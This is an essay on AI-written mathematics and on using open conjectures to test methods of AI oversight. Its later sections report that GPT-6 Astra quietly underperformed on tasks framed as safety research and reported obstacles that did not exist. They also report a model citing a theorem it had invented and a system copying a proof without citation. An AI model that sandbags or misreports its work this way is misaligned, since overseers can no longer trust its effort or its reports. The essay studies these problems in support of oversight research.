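In August 2026, OpenAI released AI-written solutions to ten well-known problems, each with a Lean proof. In October it released 722 AI-written manuscripts, with Lean proofs for fewer than half of their main results. After both releases, mathematicians had to work out what the results meant and whose ideas they used. For the October manuscripts, they often also had to judge whether the proofs were correct.

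### Ten results in August

The August results came from an internal version of Astra, then OpenAI's next major model. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people used the same model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. The company put the token cost at roughly $2,000 for all ten problems, or about $200 each. Willison had understood the $2,000 as the cost of a single problem. The figure excludes the cost of failed attempts, an omission that an expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* criticized.

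Two of the ten results settled problems on Bloom's list. One resolved problem 183, and the other resolved problems 146 and 180. Problem 183 is the easiest to explain. Take n points, join every pair with a line, and give each line one of k colours. If n is large enough, some three points must be joined to each other by lines of the same colour. Let R(k) be the smallest n for which this always happens. For example, R(2) = 6 and R(3) = 17.

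A simple colouring shows that R(k) is more than 2ᵏ. We label 2ᵏ points with the different strings of k zeros and ones, and colour the line between two points according to the first position where their strings differ. If three points were joined by lines of one colour, their strings would need three different digits in the same position, but there are only two digits. Erdős asked for the limit of R(k)^(1/k) as k grows. Astra proved that R(k) eventually exceeds Cᵏ for every constant C, so the limit is infinite.

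Someone who knows the problem can check a Lean statement of this result fairly quickly, because it needs only graphs and colourings. Another of the ten results disproves Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that certain infinite groups are determined by algebraic objects called von Neumann algebras. A formal version has to define those algebras and the right class of groups, so a reader has much more to check.

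SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that the Lean files contain no `sorry`. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a file for comparing the formal statements with the open problems. The file lists twelve Lean declarations, the axioms they use, and their review status, "agent-reviewed", which suggests that an AI agent, not a mathematician, made the comparison.

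### The citation dispute

Specialists who read the 249 pages soon objected. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports complaints about two of the ten results. The specialists did not dispute the correctness of the proofs.

The first concerns how densely equal balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, said that OpenAI's proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper Miller co-wrote, but presents that argument as new. Miller called the practice systematic and deliberate.

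The second concerns sofic groups. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the symmetries of an object. A group is sofic if rearrangements of a finite set can imitate any finite part of the group as closely as one likes. Mathematicians had wondered since 1999 whether every group is sofic, and Astra constructed one that isn't. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, and some colleagues found that the key step combined ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper. Andreas Thom, a coauthor of the 2019 paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary."

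Fournier-Facio thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to credit these ideas properly in the paper, and blamed the company's publicity. The announcement said at first that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". This suggested that the field was stuck, although mathematicians had published two of the necessary ideas within about the previous ten years. The phrase was defensible only in the narrow sense that nobody had previously produced a non-sofic group. OpenAI removed it. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for the results' correctness, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, and would make small updates to the paper.

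The Lean proofs could not settle either complaint. The kernel would accept the sphere-packing proof whether the model had invented Miller's argument independently or learned it in training. Formalization can even hide a proof's reliance on earlier work. An author writing in prose usually cites a recent theorem instead of proving it again. Mathlib contains few recent research results, so a Lean file often has to include a full proof of the borrowed theorem, which makes the file look self-contained.

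A specialist has to compare the proof with the earlier paper to decide whether a citation is missing. If the two share a distinctive argument, the new paper should cite the old one, regardless of how the model found the argument. The charge of deliberate misconduct needs more evidence, because it depends on what people at OpenAI knew. The model's narrations of its thinking, which OpenAI published with the proofs, can't show what the model had learned from its training data.

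In its remarks on attribution, OpenAI argued that people should not claim authorship of a proof that an AI system generated. That is reasonable, but it doesn't address the credit due to the mathematicians whose ideas the system used.

In September, hours before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released AI-assisted work on related equations. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the problem after hearing about his and Alpöge's research and copying their unusual approach. OpenAI denied having had access to their work. This case is harder to check because the accusation concerns ideas that may have spread before publication, so comparing the proof with published papers isn't enough.

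### 722 manuscripts in October

On October 6, OpenAI put 722 manuscripts on GitHub, organized into 372 families of related results. A family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. An unnamed internal model produced the manuscripts in an evaluation of about 4,000 problems. OpenAI had expanded the evaluation because its existing mathematics benchmarks no longer challenged the model. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

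The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate solutions to certain hard problems. Another manuscript shows that the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the primes are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Alex Kontorovich wrote that this result would have earned a person "an instant Fields Medal". A third result lowers the exponent for matrix multiplication from about 2.37 to 2.25, so multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes roughly n^2.25 steps for very large n.

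OpenAI said it had posed about 4,000 problems, the kind of number that was missing in August. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but this isn't quite a success rate, because one family may answer several problems and, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company published only the results it judged significant enough. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wanted OpenAI to also name the problems its model had failed to solve.

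Some mathematicians also doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of certain questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports their suggestion that the model may have posed these questions itself. If so, the 4,000 would not be a list that people had fixed in advance, unlike FrontierMath Erdős.

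OpenAI had consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel at the Institute for Advanced Study. The panel had urged companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind a result and not to use results as marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI disclosed the average computing power but not the model's name or the full prompts. One instruction to the model, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, was to aim for a full solution even if the problem was open.

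### Lean coverage and withdrawn papers

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports, based on the repository, that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization. If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 156 results had a formal proof and 216 did not. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* quotes a broadly similar figure from a company representative, who said that about half of the results were released without full verification.

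For a formalized result, a reader still has to compare the Lean theorem with the result stated in the manuscript. This is easiest for the Erdős problems in Epoch AI's benchmark, because Adamczewski and Bloom had published formal statements of them the month before. Anyone can run OpenAI's Lean proofs of those problems through Comparator, using Epoch's file as the trusted copy. The release settled many of the 17 benchmark problems solved by October 29, though Epoch's own runs had solved five of the 17 first. Results in fields such as operator algebras are less likely to have an independent formal statement, so a reader may have only OpenAI's version.

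OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7. Retraction Watch reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had a Lean proof. In a formal version, Lean would have rejected the faulty step, and the other two papers could not have used its conclusion. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements. It keeps the earlier versions public, so readers can see when a theorem has changed.

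Accounts differ on who found the sign error. OpenAI credited an internal audit, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credited outside experts. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but that counts only the problems found within a day. In late November, Infobae still reported just three withdrawals. The newsletter thezvi argues that verification must be fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would have found far more if it weren't. This is a fair argument for the famous results, which attract hostile readers, but it gives little reason to trust an unformalized manuscript that no specialist has opened. Sutherland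 expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

### Who read the manuscripts

Nobody appears to have published a count of the manuscripts people had read by December 2026. The most specific figure comes from Kevin Buzzard, who looked at 30 papers close to his specialty in number theory, about 4% of the release. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to go through the list of abstracts, which is about 40 pages long.

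The First Proof project needed 30 experts for 39 submissions. At that ratio, full refereeing of the 719 remaining manuscripts would require about 550 experts, and many would have to come from the same few specialties.

Mathematicians mostly looked at papers near their own research. The August release had shown why this matters, since Miller recognized an argument from his own paper and Fournier-Facio knew the literature on sofic groups. A general reader with a Lean file would probably have missed both connections. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the October papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

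Poor writing can make the main idea even harder to extract. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University said a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. In *Why are we even doing all this?*, Gambhir (2026) mocked the release as a list of "highly obscure barely-readable facts". In August, however, Thom had posted a short summary of the non-sofic construction on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for researchers, so other group theorists did not have to find the idea themselves.

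OpenAI published abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for 10 of the 372 families and promised clearer writing in future releases. It also said it would pay for workshops and conferences on the results. Those events could bring more readers, but the Association for Human Mathematics called on mathematicians to stop working with the company. The association described publishing more than 700 files at once as a show of power, not scholarship.

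### The Fields medallists' declaration

Mathematicians had raised similar objections before the October release. Twenty-five Fields Medal winners issued a declaration on September 11, which Tao (2026) published on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accept that AI systems can now solve major open problems, but they object to companies using such problems as a benchmark, which they call "detrimental to the science of mathematics, and to the mathematical community".

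第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026) summarizes their argument, which treats solved problems as a proxy for understanding. A famous problem used to be a good measure because solving it normally required new concepts or methods. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution, sometimes for decades, until students could learn it. If a company optimizes a model to produce solutions quickly, the number of solved problems can rise without much of this happening. Rushed announcements also leave too little time to identify the new ideas and cite earlier work. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a signatory, compared the result to being dropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it.

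Henry Cohn, whose work with Noam Elkies gave the threshold in the August sphere-packing result its name, adds a practical reason. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that people can't separate useful answers from understanding, because those who lack the understanding don't know which questions to ask. Programmers use "technical debt" to mean work that a quick solution leaves for later.

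Some replies came from mathematicians who shared part of the concern. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that people learn from working on problems, even when they fail. But he describes a spectrum from mathematicians who seek understanding in order to solve problems to those who solve problems in order to understand, and he does not want to call the first attitude wrong. This is a good objection to the declaration's account of what mathematics is for. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about AI companies, since mathematicians who mainly enjoy solving problems may lose even more when a model solves them first.

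Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) contains two other replies. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested, and he sees formally verified AI proofs as an extension of this practice. He also thinks that if a famous problem turns out to be easy for machines, that is itself a discovery. His argument depends heavily on the proofs being formally verified, and most of the main results in October were not.

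M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU in Munich, replies that nobody should be surprised when companies have different goals from mathematicians. Doğan also thinks the declaration should have been more critical of universities and journals, which rewarded people for producing papers long before AI systems became good at it. This point arguably strengthens the declaration's argument about proxies.

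Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* compares the medallists' fears to earlier worries about ballpoint pens and calculators, most of which did not come true. The comparison is weak because a calculator does one step of a mathematician's work, while OpenAI's model produced finished theorems.

It is too early to know whether the releases have harmed mathematics as a whole, but some of the harm to individuals is clear. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, wrote that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had been working toward a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. Tao worries most about young mathematicians who may lose years of work, according to Bumiller's *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'*. OpenAI's account also supports the declaration's claim that companies are racing. The company says it spent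 millions of dollars applying its model to the Millennium Prize Problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

### Fewer unsolved problems for tests

The releases also removed many problems that could have tested later models. By one ranking that thezvi cites, October's results covered 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, or 18%. Any such ranking is debatable, but a similar share of the problems in FrontierMath Erdős were solved within two months, counting solutions from all sources.

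Researchers can still use a solved problem with a trustworthy proof to test whether an AI judge recognizes correct arguments. The problems behind the roughly 216 unformalized results are less useful. A later model may have seen the manuscripts in training, so its answers no longer show that it can solve the problems unaided. Nobody can yet be sure that the manuscripts are right, so they can't serve as ground truth either. The problems in the three withdrawn papers are also less useful as tests, because a model could learn most of an argument from a paper and only have to repair it.

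OpenAI knows which of the 4,000 problems its model tried and failed to solve, and can give the same ones to its next model. Outsiders don't have that list, so they can't tell whether a strong model has failed on an open problem or nobody has tried it.

Mathematicians and AI systems can always pose new questions, and Google DeepMind's repository still has well over a thousand open statements. Well-known problems are much harder to replace, because specialists haven't spent decades trying to solve a question that a model generated last week. Decades of failed attempts are evidence that a problem is difficult and that no solution is hidden in the literature.

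## Using open conjectures to test methods of oversight

After OpenAI's October release, mathematicians had to decide how far to trust arguments from a model that had solved problems they couldn't. To test a method for making such decisions, a researcher must eventually learn which decisions were right.

Nobody knows whether an open conjecture is true when the test is run, so even the leading specialist can serve as an overseer. This is closer to the situation that oversight researchers worry about. When experts already know the answer, the researcher has to recruit overseers who know less. An open conjecture also means that the AI system can't recite a published solution and the researcher can't give the answer away by accident. However, scoring has to wait for a proof, which may take years or never come.

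### Who holds the answer

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites a 2022 paper by Bowman and colleagues on how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. In an older design that dates back to the 2022 paper, non-experts try to answer hard questions with an AI model's help, and researchers compare their answers with those experts already have. If the non-experts come close to the experts, the method has bridged that particular gap in knowledge.

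Later experiments compared consultancy and debate as ways to help a judge who knows less than the model. In consultancy, the judge questions the model about the single answer it defends. In debate, the judge also hears a second model defend the opposite answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* summarizes experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. With human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

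This comparison also works with open conjectures, because researchers don't need to know which answer is wrong. If a coin toss decides whether a consultant argues for a conjecture or for its negation, the consultant will be on the wrong side about half the time.

The older design has a different weakness. It uses the gap between non-experts and experts as a proxy for the gap between experts and a more capable AI system, but a method that closes the first gap may not close the second.

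Evaluators can limit how many people know the answer by using problems that someone has solved but not published. The First Proof project did this in February 2026, when it challenged AI systems with problems from mathematicians' unpublished work.

### First Proof

*First Proof* (2026), the paper that launched the project, posed ten research questions and posted encrypted answers online. Anyone could try the questions, but the organizers did not grade the attempts, so entrants had to rely on their own judgement and informal discussion. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and at first believed that its proof for problem 2 was likely correct. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. It still gave at least five of the ten proofs a high chance of being correct.

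For the second batch, in June, the organizers ran and graded everything themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how they kept the answers secret. Contributors agreed not to discuss their problems with AI systems, except through a service that retains no data. Each wrote a proof of at most eight pages and recorded in advance what was new about it and how hard it had been. The contributors then tried the problems on several AI models, with a 30-minute limit. This step eliminated two candidate problems. A model immediately reduced one to a published result, and for the other, an AI search found a paper from which the answer quickly followed.

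First Proof's referees saw the submissions under animal names. They could pass a proof with an error if it needed only minor revisions, meaning that they trusted a mathematician in the field to fix the error without anyone checking the correction. A pass is therefore a looser standard than acceptance by Lean's kernel, which rejects a proof with any gap.

The referees found that AI systems often handled the routine parts of an argument in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest steps. In an extreme case, on Problem 4, about maps between four-dimensional rectangles, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem from an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem, and easily deduced the required result. Guth's paper contains no such theorem. The model had invented one essentially equivalent to what it had to prove. All three referees noticed, but an overseer who checked only the deduction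 would have found nothing wrong.

The main ideas of a solution can be in the training data even when the solution itself is secret. Problem 2 was a variant of a theorem about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz published in 2025. Three of the four systems solved it by adapting Schwartz's proof. One followed parts of the proof line by line, including its labels, without citing it.

The third batch, in October 2026, introduced a penalty for wrong answers. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a mean of at least 0.5 counted as a pass. A blank answer or an acknowledged partial result scored zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that the penalty makes the burden of reading an incorrect proof part of the evaluation. If a correct proof always earned 1 and a wrong one −1, a proof with probability p of being correct would earn 2p − 1 on average, so a system should submit it only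 if p is above one half.

ProofCouncil, an academic team's system that calls several commercial models, passed nine of the ten problems. GPT-6 Astra on its own passed seven. First Proof (2026) puts the cost at $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for GPT-6 Astra. MerLean, another academic system, passed four, and Anthropic's Siege passed three. Humanize, built on a model that anyone can download, passed none.

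*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege declined to answer five of the ten problems. Three of its five submissions passed (60%), compared with seven of ten (70%) for GPT-6 Astra, which submitted answers to every problem. Declining did not visibly make Siege's remaining answers more reliable than Astra's, but five submissions are far too few to settle this.

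Adamczewski and Bloom see it as an advantage that every First Proof problem is solvable and of known difficulty, but they warn that such problems are limited in number and might not challenge current systems enough. The third batch supports the worry about difficulty, since at least one system solved each of its problems. Every batch also needs new contributors and about 30 referees.

| | Experts know the answer | Withheld solution | Open conjecture |
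|---|---|---|---|
| Possible overseers | Non-experts | Anyone outside the small group that knows the solution | Anyone |
| Time of the verdict | Immediate | Immediate for the answer, days for a proof | When someone resolves the conjecture, if ever |
| What the verdict covers | The answer | The answer and the written proof | The formal statement |
| Main cost | Experts' answers | Unpublished results and referees | Waiting, and reviewing formal statements |

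### A forecasting test on open conjectures

With open conjectures, the researcher needs neither an unpublished solution nor a panel of referees. A test could work as follows.

1. The researcher chooses conjectures whose formal statements mathematicians have reviewed, and fixes the list.
2. Overseers read each conjecture and state a probability that it is true, before seeing any AI argument.
3. One AI system argues in prose for the conjecture and another argues against it. The overseers read both arguments and state a new probability.
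4. The researcher locks both forecasts.
5. A separate AI prover tries to prove or disprove each formal statement in Lean until a date fixed in advance. If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the researcher scores the forecasts.

A simple way to score a forecast is the squared error, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability that the conjecture is true, and o is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. An overseer who forecasts 0.8 gets an error of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the conjecture is true and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is false. An overseer who always forecasts 0.5 gets 0.25 either way.

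This score rewards honesty. If an overseer believes that a conjecture is true with probability q but reports p, the expected error is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The second term doesn't depend on the report, so the best choice is p = q. An overseer who believes the probability is 0.8 and reports 0.8 expects an error of 0.16, while reporting 1 raises the expected error to 0.20.

The first forecast matters because overseers may know something before they read the AI arguments. If 80% of the resolved conjectures turn out to be true, someone who ignores the arguments and always forecasts 0.8 will have an average squared error of 0.16. The useful measure is how much the arguments improve on the overseers' first forecasts. Suppose the arguments move an overseer from 0.6 to 0.8. If the conjecture is true, the squared error falls by 0.12, from 0.16 to 0.04. If it is false, the error rises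 by 0.28, from 0.36 to 0.64. Such changes reduce the average error only if more than 70% of the conjectures where overseers make them are true.

Detecting a large effect takes a manageable number of verdicts. If reading the arguments moves overseers' forecasts from 0.5 to 0.8 for one side or the other, and they are right 80% of the time, their average squared error falls by 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.24 across conjectures. The improvement would then reach twice its standard error after about 30 verdicts. In Google DeepMind's frozen sample, 13 of 100 open statements received formal proofs in about half a year. At that rate, a researcher would have to start with about 230 statements to get 30 verdicts in the same time.

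Comparing debate with consultancy would take longer. If they differed by only 0.03, with the same variation between conjectures, the researcher would need about 260 verdicts. Those verdicts should also come from unrelated problems. Nearly the same argument settled Problems 728, 729 and 401, so verdicts on those three would provide much less information than verdicts on three unrelated problems.

### The verdict covers only the statement

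A forecast can be right for a bad reason. Guth's proposition in problem 4 is true, so an overseer who trusted ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's citation of an invented theorem and gave the proposition a probability of 0.95 would score very well, with a squared error of only 0.0025. But an overseer who believed an argument for the wrong answer would be penalized. On problem 1 of the same batch, for example, Princeton's system tried to prove that the answer was no when it was yes.

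This is a serious limitation, because the overseer of an AI system often needs to know whether its reasoning is sound, not just whether a particular conclusion is true. A system that reaches true conclusions through invented theorems will probably reach a false one before long. Random assignment of sides helps somewhat, because half of the arguments will defend false claims, and an overseer who can't recognize bad reasoning should lose points on those.

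A researcher can also ask for a second forecast, of whether the argument itself is correct. Scoring this forecast requires either referees or a formal version of the argument. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a way to label individual steps. A language model writes a proof attempt in which each prose step has a matching formal step. Lean checks the formal steps in order, and each result becomes the label of the matching prose step.

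Lean may reject a proof because the argument is false or incomplete, or because someone has translated a correct argument badly into Lean (*Magenta*, 2026). LeanPRM therefore keeps only proofs whose first failure is a mathematical error. Its labels still depend on the formal step having the same meaning as the prose, which Lean can't check.

The same difficulty affects the conjecture as a whole. Suppose overseers read Ben Green's problem 58 in English and give it a 0.8 probability of being true, and a prover then refutes the Lean version with N = 1. Scoring the forecast against that result would give the overseers a squared error of 0.64 for a mistake in the formal statement. Someone who hasn't seen the forecasts should therefore compare each resolved statement with its source and discard the verdict if they don't match. People who know the forecasts may look harder for errors in the statement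 when the result makes the overseers look bad.

### Keeping the verdict hidden

If the AI system arguing for a conjecture is allowed to submit a Lean proof, the overseers only have to run the checker. This is an excellent way to settle the conjecture, but it doesn't test the method of oversight. The two sides must therefore argue in prose, and the formal proof must be hidden from the overseers until they have given their forecasts.

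An AI overseer with internet access might find the verdict online. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) deals with a similar risk in a test that scores AI checkers against First Proof's referee reports. The test allows web searches but blocks GitHub and the First Proof website, and the researchers audit the list of sites the checkers visit. A test using open conjectures would also have to block the forums where people announce new proofs, such as the one on Bloom's site.

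Testers can also avoid the long wait by using hidden verdicts. A company that has formal proofs but hasn't published them can test outside overseers on problems that are still open as far as those overseers know. OpenAI could have done this before October 6 with the roughly 156 main results for which it had Lean proofs. This is in effect the First Proof design with an AI system as the contributor. Outsiders would need some assurance that the company hadn't chosen which cases to report after seeing the forecasts. The company could provide it by publishing an encrypted list of the problems and verdicts beforehand, as First Proof did with its first answers.

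### Which conjectures get a verdict

Scoring only the resolved conjectures can make an oversight method look better than it is. In a hypothetical example, overseers judge 200 conjectures, half fairly easy and half hard, and a forecast counts as right if it is on the correct side of 0.5.

| Group | Conjectures | Overseers right | Resolved within a year | Right among the resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
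| Easier | 100 | 90 | 60 | 54 |
| Harder | 100 | 60 | 10 | 6 |
| All | 200 | 150 (75%) | 70 | 60 (86%) |

The overseers are right on 75% of the conjectures, but the researcher measures 86%. The resolved conjectures in each group are typical of that group, so the error arises entirely because six out of seven resolved conjectures are from the easier group.

If the researcher had sorted the conjectures by difficulty in advance, giving the two groups equal weight would recover the true 75%. But people find out how hard a conjecture is mainly by trying to solve it. The number of earlier papers or a specialist's rating would help, though experts failed to solve problem 548 for six decades and it still had a short proof. The estimate for the harder group, which matters most for oversight, would also be very uncertain, because six right out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about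 26% to 88%.

Without assumptions about the 130 unresolved cases, the overseers' overall accuracy could be anywhere from 30%, if they were wrong about all of them, to 95%, if they were right about all of them.

Whether a conjecture is true can also affect its chance of being settled. A search can find counterexamples to some false conjectures, while a true one needs a general proof. Suppose that 50 of 100 conjectures are true, and that within a year the prover settles 30 false ones but only 10 true ones. An overseer who gives every conjecture a 0.2 probability of being true will have an average Brier score of 0.19 on the settled ones, which looks better than guessing. On all 100, the average would be 0.34, which is much worse than guessing.

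The labelled share can be small. In the October release, about 156 results had Lean proofs, which is at most about 4% of the problems OpenAI had posed, and even some of these may not count as labelled. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems in the release and special cases for another 27%, and a special case usually can't settle a forecast about the whole conjecture. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues also wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

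They also count 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, as counterexamples. Counterexamples were a minority of the release, but this doesn't show that true and false conjectures were equally likely to be settled, because nobody knows how many of the unsolved ones are true.

A subtler bias arises if the same model writes the arguments and later searches for the proof. It will tend to resolve the conjectures for which it already had a good argument, so overseers will appear better at judging its arguments than they are. Using a different company's model as the prover would reduce this bias but not remove it, since models from different companies often succeed on the same problems.

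### When the AI system returns nothing

When a prover leaves a conjecture unresolved, the researcher has no score and often can't tell whether the prover was unable to solve the problem or didn't try as hard as it could. The second possibility was mostly a theoretical concern until OpenAI reported a real case in November 2026.

In August, OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was abandoning working solutions on safety research and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. One project was stuck for days until the researcher switched to another model. To test this, the company prepared pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one looked like safety research and the other like research on improving AI capabilities, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*.

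Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capabilities research. The technical work was the same in both cases, so a lack of ability can't explain the difference. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

Reading the model's written reasoning would have caught little of this. IT之家 reports that the gap was 5 percentage points after the researchers removed open refusals, and 4.7 after they also removed cases where the reasoning contained a decision to withhold help. It shrank to 0.75 only when they removed every case where the reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt.

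thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who suggested that the model finds such tasks "sketchy" but doesn't want to refuse openly. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits that explanation. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding its abilities to influence decisions about its release, though it couldn't rule out motives that never appeared in the model's reasoning. For someone interpreting a failed proof search, the motive matters less than the fact that a model can quietly do less than it is able to.

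If withholding effort cut a model's success rate by 40%, the drop would be very hard to detect on hard conjectures. Suppose the model resolves 3% of them with full effort and 1.8% when it withholds effort. A researcher would need about 1,300 conjectures under each condition for the difference to reach twice its standard error, and FrontierMath Erdős has 68.

Problems that a model has already solved are much more useful for detecting withheld effort than conjectures it has never solved. GPT-6 Astra resolved problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts. If it repeatedly failed on them after the task was reworded, lack of ability would be a poor explanation. Contamination doesn't invalidate this check, because having seen the solution should make success easier. The check can show that a model is withholding effort on these problems, but a success doesn't prove that it is trying its best on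 an unsolved conjecture.

Oversight researchers should also be careful about how they describe their experiments. A prompt that presents a mathematical debate as a test for catching dishonest AI systems could trigger the reluctance that OpenAI observed. If one side of the debate holds back, overseers will see a weak argument and may wrongly conclude that the claim is false. The prompt may well not have this effect, since an argument about Sidon sets raises fewer ethical doubts than training a model to evade monitoring, but researchers can easily check by using a neutral prompt for half of the conjectures.

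An open refusal is easier to deal with. When Siege declined half of the First Proof problems, the organizers knew which ones, though not whether it could have solved them.

### Experiments so far

Researchers have tried several parts of the forecasting design separately. LeanPRM used Lean to label 10,634 proofs step by step and set aside another 200 as a benchmark for AI proof checkers. The labels give formal verdicts on prose arguments, which are the hardest part to obtain, but the proofs start from theorem statements instead of open conjectures.

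*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* instead uses human verdicts. It starts with the 39 submissions from First Proof's second batch and drops one of the four systems because its proofs contained so many errors, which leaves at most 30 proofs. Of these, it keeps only the proofs that every referee judged essentially flawless or every referee judged in need of major revision. This makes the ground truth more reliable but removes the proofs that experts found hard to judge, so a checker's accuracy on the rest will probably overstate how well it would do on disputed arguments.

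*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies debates in which weaker language models judge stronger ones. It cites earlier research in which strong AI judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, but also favoured longer answers, answers in a certain position and their own output. All three biases could affect an AI overseer reading two arguments about a conjecture. To reduce these biases, a researcher can limit the arguments' length, swap their order and use a judge made by a different company from the debating models.

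At the other extreme, *OpenProblemBench* (2026) uses 82 open problems but relies on AI judges for the verdicts. GPT-6 Astra had the highest solve rate under every judge. This agreement supports the ranking, but the paper acknowledges that the judges may share errors, so their agreement doesn't show how often they approve wrong solutions. This concern deserves attention because a high share of the answers that AI checkers approved in the Aletheia and UQ trials were wrong. *OpenProblemBench* recommends that experts grade a sample of solutions, including some on which all the judges agreed, without knowing the AI verdicts.

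None of these experiments scored human or AI judges on conjectures that were open when judged and later settled by a formal proof.

### Fields without proof checkers

People want oversight methods mainly for questions that no proof checker can settle, such as whether a drug is safe or whether an AI company's plan for its next model is sound. A method that works on conjectures may not work on these questions.

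Mathematics is in some ways unusually easy to oversee. Its terms have exact definitions, and a single false step invalidates a proof. In a debate, the opposing system can point to that step and the overseer can concentrate on it. An argument about a drug, by contrast, combines many pieces of uncertain evidence, and a weakness in one of them may hardly matter. An AI system could more easily mislead the overseer by choosing which evidence to present. If debate helped overseers judge conjectures, this alone would be only modest evidence that it helps them judge arguments about drugs.

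A method of oversight that fails under the friendly conditions of mathematics is more likely to fail elsewhere too, but not certain to. The hard step in a research proof may be incomprehensible without years of training, whereas a doctor or a well-informed patient can often understand each piece of evidence about a drug. A debate that fails because overseers can't follow the mathematics might still succeed in a field where they can follow the arguments but lack the time to find them.

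A stronger reason for caution is OpenAI's report that Astra worked less effectively on the same code when the comments and names suggested safety research. An AI system's behaviour can therefore change with the apparent purpose of a task, even when the technical content stays the same. If a model argues honestly about van der Waerden numbers, that is only weak evidence that it will argue honestly about whether its successor is safe to release.

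Findings about overseers seem more likely to carry over to other fields. If people trust a mathematical argument more because its routine parts are meticulous, they will probably do the same in medicine or engineering, and mathematics offers an unusually clean way to measure how much this misleads them. Overconfidence probably carries over as well. An overseer who reports 95% confidence but is right only 70% of the time on conjectures has a habit that training could correct, and calibration can be compared across fields because the same scoring rule applies.

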